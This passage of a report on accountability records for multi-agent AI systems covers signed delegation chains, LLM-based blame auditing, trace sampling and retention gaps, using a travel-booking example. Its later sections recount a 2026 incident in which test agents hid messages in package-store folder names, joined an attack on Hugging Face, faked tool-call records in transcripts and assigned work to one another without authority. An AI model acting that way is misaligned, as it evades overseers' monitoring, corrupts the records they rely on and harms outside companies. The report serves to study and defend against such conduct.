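With this design, the orchestrator could change Mara's 200 euros to 400 without leaving any evidence. Keeping the originator's signature in the chain, as the first block of Prakash's token does, would prevent that.

The full set of checks took a median of 5.1 milliseconds and increased the request's size from 513 to 3,870 bytes. The insurer's agent also accepts each authorization only once, to stop anyone from reusing it. If Mara's payment service did the same and had accepted her authorization just before the timeout at 09:03, it would have refused the retry an hour later, even for a 180-euro ticket. Donno and colleagues did not test how such a system should recover from a failed attempt.

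### Using signed records to find who was responsible

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Verified Execution Trace, which combines signatures with a hash chain. It is for systems with no orchestrator, where each agent does part of a task and passes the rest on. The user signs the first message, which includes a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs what it did, what remains and a hash of the previous message, and forwards the whole trace.

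In Mara's case, the purchase subagent's software would therefore have received her signed request, including the price limit that the orchestrator's instruction omitted. The software would automatically check that nobody had changed the deadline or the permitted agents. It wouldn't compare the price limit, which is ordinary text in the request, so the subagent's model would have to read the original and notice that the limit was missing from the instruction.

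The trace can't always show which agent is at fault. If a signature fails to verify, either the sender sent a faulty message or the receiver is falsely accusing the sender, and the auditor has to blame both. The auditor also has to blame both agents when a task disappears between them. The protocol can't prevent an agent from signing two different messages for the same step. It can detect such a fork, but the auditor can prove the misconduct only after obtaining both signed messages.

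Other misconduct breaks no rule of the protocol, such as signing a wrong answer. For these cases, Laws and colleagues give the trace to a language model and ask it to name the culprit. They measured the auditor with two scores, where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of agents it blames and $A_m$ is the malicious one:

$$\text{recall} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_m \in \mathcal{B} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

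Across 13 kinds of attack on a system of four agents, the auditor's average recall was 98 percent and its average precision was 83 percent. Precision was lower because the auditor always blamed two agents for four of the 13 kinds. Laws and colleagues claim that it correctly attributes 98 percent of attacks, but that figure includes cases in which it also blamed an innocent agent.

These scores are far higher than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose best model identified the type of fault on its first guess only about a quarter of the time. But the auditor had an easier task, because Laws and colleagues told it that an attack had occurred and that at most one agent was malicious, so it only had to choose among a few agents. They also never tested it on a trace without an attack, so we don't know how often it would flag an agent when nothing was wrong. Its weakest result, 83 percent recall,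 was for an agent that passed on a corrupted intermediate result, which is the closest of the 13 to an orchestrator that drops a limit.

### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the Lyon booking had all of these protections and nobody stole a key. Mara's software signed a limit of 200 euros, but the orchestrator and the purchase subagent both signed a delegation without a limit. The subagent's deployer signed the record of the 340-euro payment, and an independent log issued a receipt for each record. Every signature would be valid even though the payment exceeded Mara's limit.

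An auditor could then trust that each record came from its stated source and that both sides agreed to the delegation. The signatures wouldn't show that the payment was within Mara's limit, that she wanted that train, or that the fare was sensible. *HDP* concedes that a manipulated agent could add a genuine hop with a misleading summary, and Liu and Yu concede that a deployer would faithfully sign a harmful output. Mara would still need somebody to compare 340 with 200 to get her refund, but the signatures would stop the travel company from quietly changing either number first.

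## Which actions leave no record?

Signatures can't help an auditor verify the 340-euro payment if no program recorded it or if the trace store deleted the record after a week. Most gaps like these come from ordinary settings that operators choose to save money or protect privacy, rather than from cheating.

### How sampling breaks up a delegation

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces. In head sampling, the first program decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it, and passes that decision to later programs, which follow it. Sigelman and colleagues reported that the first production version of Dapper kept about one trace in 1,024. That is enough to study recurring events such as slow searches, but it would probably miss a single event such as Mara's booking.

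Suppose her delegation covers three traces: the original booking, the retry, and a cancellation she sends the next morning. If the operator keeps 10 percent of traces and chooses each one independently, the chance of keeping all three is:

$$0.1^3 = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

The chance of keeping at least one of the three traces is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27 percent. An investigator who finds any of them will have an incomplete record of this delegation more than 99 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping all three, the operator would have to keep about 96.5 percent of all traces.

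The operator could do better with the same storage by sampling delegations instead of traces. Each program would calculate a number from the delegation's identifier and keep the trace if the number fell in the lowest tenth of the range. The programs would then keep or discard Mara's three traces together, and the chance of having all three would rise to 10 percent. But this works only if the identifier reaches every program, including the one that runs the retry.

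Head sampling also can't account for what an agent does later. For model calls, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that programs should supply when a span opens because sampling may depend on them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these would show that a call would lead to a 340-euro payment.

In tail sampling, a collector waits until a trace seems complete before deciding whether to keep it. A common rule is to keep every trace that contains an error. In Mara's case, this rule would keep the trace of the failed payment, in which no money moved, but might drop the trace of the successful 340-euro purchase. The operator would need another rule that keeps every trace with a call to `pay`.

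### Missing tools, missing text and old traces

A tool without instrumentation produces no spans of its own. Suppose the purchase subagent writes and runs a short program that emails Mara's itinerary to a hotel. The trace might contain a single span for running the code and no record of the email. Lost context is a milder problem because the spans still exist, though an investigator can't connect them.

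Even a complete trace may be deleted before someone needs it. According to Sigelman and colleagues, Dapper's users wanted traces kept for at least two weeks. That suits engineers looking for a fault, but Mara might not notice the price until her card statement arrives a month later. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest an agent's consequential actions afterwards. In practice, that requires keeping the records beyond the period for complaints.

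Even if the operator turns on optional recording of prompts and outputs, OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to offer filters and to truncate messages. If the stored copy of the orchestrator's message ends after 100 characters, it may look the same whether the orchestrator left out the 200-euro limit or put it in the last sentence. An investigator could then blame the orchestrator for leaving out text that the logging software cut. Recording the message's original length would at least show that text was missing.

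### What an empty field can mean

An empty delegation field on the 340-euro payment could mean any of these:

| State | What happened | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Not delegated | The subagent bought the ticket on its own initiative. | "None", and the name of the component that established this |
| Not recorded | The orchestrator delegated the purchase, but its software doesn't record delegations. | A separate statement of what this software records |
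| Not known | A component looked for a delegation and couldn't determine whether there was one. | "Unknown", with the reason if available |

A component should record "none" only if it has evidence that nobody delegated the work, which will be rare. Recording "unknown" is easier, and Mishra and Sharad's gateway already does it. But software that doesn't record delegations can't be relied on to report that it doesn't, so the investigator needs a separate source for that information.

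A declared list of tools can be that source if it also describes what each tool records:

```
tool              records calls   records delegation   since
query_timetable   yes             no                   2026-03-01
pay               yes             yes                  2026-03-01
issue_ticket      yes             yes                  2026-03-01
send_email        no              no                   -
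```

If a complete, unsampled trace contains no call to `issue_ticket`, the agent probably didn't issue a ticket. A missing call to `send_email` is not evidence that no email was sent, because that tool never records its calls. An empty delegation field is suspicious on `pay` but normal on `query_timetable`, where it is always empty.

OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool definitions by default because they could be large. An operator could store the definitions once per agent version and put only their hash in each trace. The operator would also have to record which tools are instrumented, because the definitions don't show that.

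The operator can also compare the trace store with another system's count. If the payment service lists 41 charges and the traces contain 40, one charge is missing from the traces. Neither check would detect an agent that used a permitted tool for a purpose nobody had anticipated.

### Which records survived the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact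 non-public information from their report.

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They created folders there and used the folder names as messages. A declared list of tools wouldn't have included the store as a messaging service, and a trace without tool arguments would have shown little more than agents running commands. The investigators could read the messages because they had much fuller records:

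| Record | Amount | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the main message board | About 1.2 million entries, forming more than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent elsewhere |
| Transcripts of agents' runs, including their reasoning | About 1,300 | Times of individual actions, and some activity lost in resets |

Wijk and colleagues used these to find that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also trace assignments from one agent to another. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction) sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big].

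No person had given PHASEONE[big] authority over the other agents, although these assignments look like a delegation chain. A record of who assigned the work would be accurate, but it would not show that anyone had authorized it. Software that reads the records can treat an assignment as permission. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. An AI agent that reviewed the incident suggested that an earlier analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

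To estimate how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They found it for 93 messages, and for six more they found only the agent. They concluded that the transcripts cover a bit over 90 percent of activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an action could plausibly be from 86 to 97 percent. The test also starts from messages, so it can't measure how many actions left neither a message nor an entry in a transcript.

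Two of the six messages came from an agent whose container had been reset. The reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the work it had done since then from its transcript. The agent later mentioned in its reasoning that it saw messages from itself that it didn't remember writing. Those messages survived because the board was separate from the agent's transcript.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which ordinary spans would have recorded. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was around nine hours. More of the tests fell in parts of the transcripts with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

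### What the investigators could not establish

The transcripts also contain false entries. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which agents had faked tool calls. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran. All the fakes they found were small tests, and they couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

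OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with the 96 faked transcripts only if the investigators received different logs, or if OpenAI meant a narrower kind of manipulation.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, although they thought this unlikely. They found signs that agents had exchanged files through outside services, but had no complete record of those exchanges. They didn't know why many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They couldn't be sure of their own analysis either, because they had delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they might not have noticed if it misled them.

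Older activity was even harder to examine. OpenAI told the investigators that a rebuild of the package store on 6 July had erased an earlier message board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Until the rebuild, many test runs shared one credential for the store, so a sign-in log couldn't have distinguished the agents.

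Connecting the two companies' records took longer than the attack. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, six days after the last successful attack on Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The companies matched their records through the stolen credentials rather than through a trace identifier that both had kept.

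### Should operators record everything?

The investigation depended on tool arguments and reasoning, which many operators don't store. But storing them for every agent would be expensive. At the top of Mishra and Sharad's simulated range, a company handles a billion events a day. A day's basic records, including the delegation fields, take up 588 gigabytes. Storing 20 kilobytes of messages with each event would add another 20 terabytes a day.

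Someone also has to read the records, and many of the transcripts in the OpenAI case ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models but couldn't check much of the analysis by hand.

Privacy is probably the stronger objection for a travel company. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data. Mara's messages might include her passport number or a medical reason for the trip, and anyone with access to the trace store could read them. The fields needed to settle her refund, such as "one train to Lyon" and "200 euros", reveal much less.

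A company could therefore keep a short record of the grant, the decision and the action for every payment, deletion, permission change or message to an outsider. It would exempt these records from sampling and keep them as long as someone might dispute the action. The full text could go into a separate store with stricter access and earlier deletion.

Saving text only when an agent calls `pay` would be too late for Mara, because the mistake happened in an earlier message between two agents. The company could hold the text of all handoffs temporarily and save it permanently if a payment follows. It would have to hold the text for longer than the queue's one-hour delay.

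Selective capture also requires knowing in advance which actions matter, and creating a folder would probably not have been listed as one. In the OpenAI case, the first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion and contained only about 30 percent of the agents' activity related to the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not learn that agents had successfully faked tool calls until they received the larger set. OpenAI could supply that set because the transcripts already existed, whereas a company that had captured only the suspicious runs would have had nothing more to give them.

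Selective capture thus seems reasonable for a booking agent with a few well-understood tools. The case for keeping full transcripts is much stronger in tests of highly capable agents that can run their own code, especially since test transcripts needn't contain customers' private messages.

Full transcripts alone wouldn't have stopped the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. On 27 June, its responders had already linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested this claim. Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity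 if they can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.
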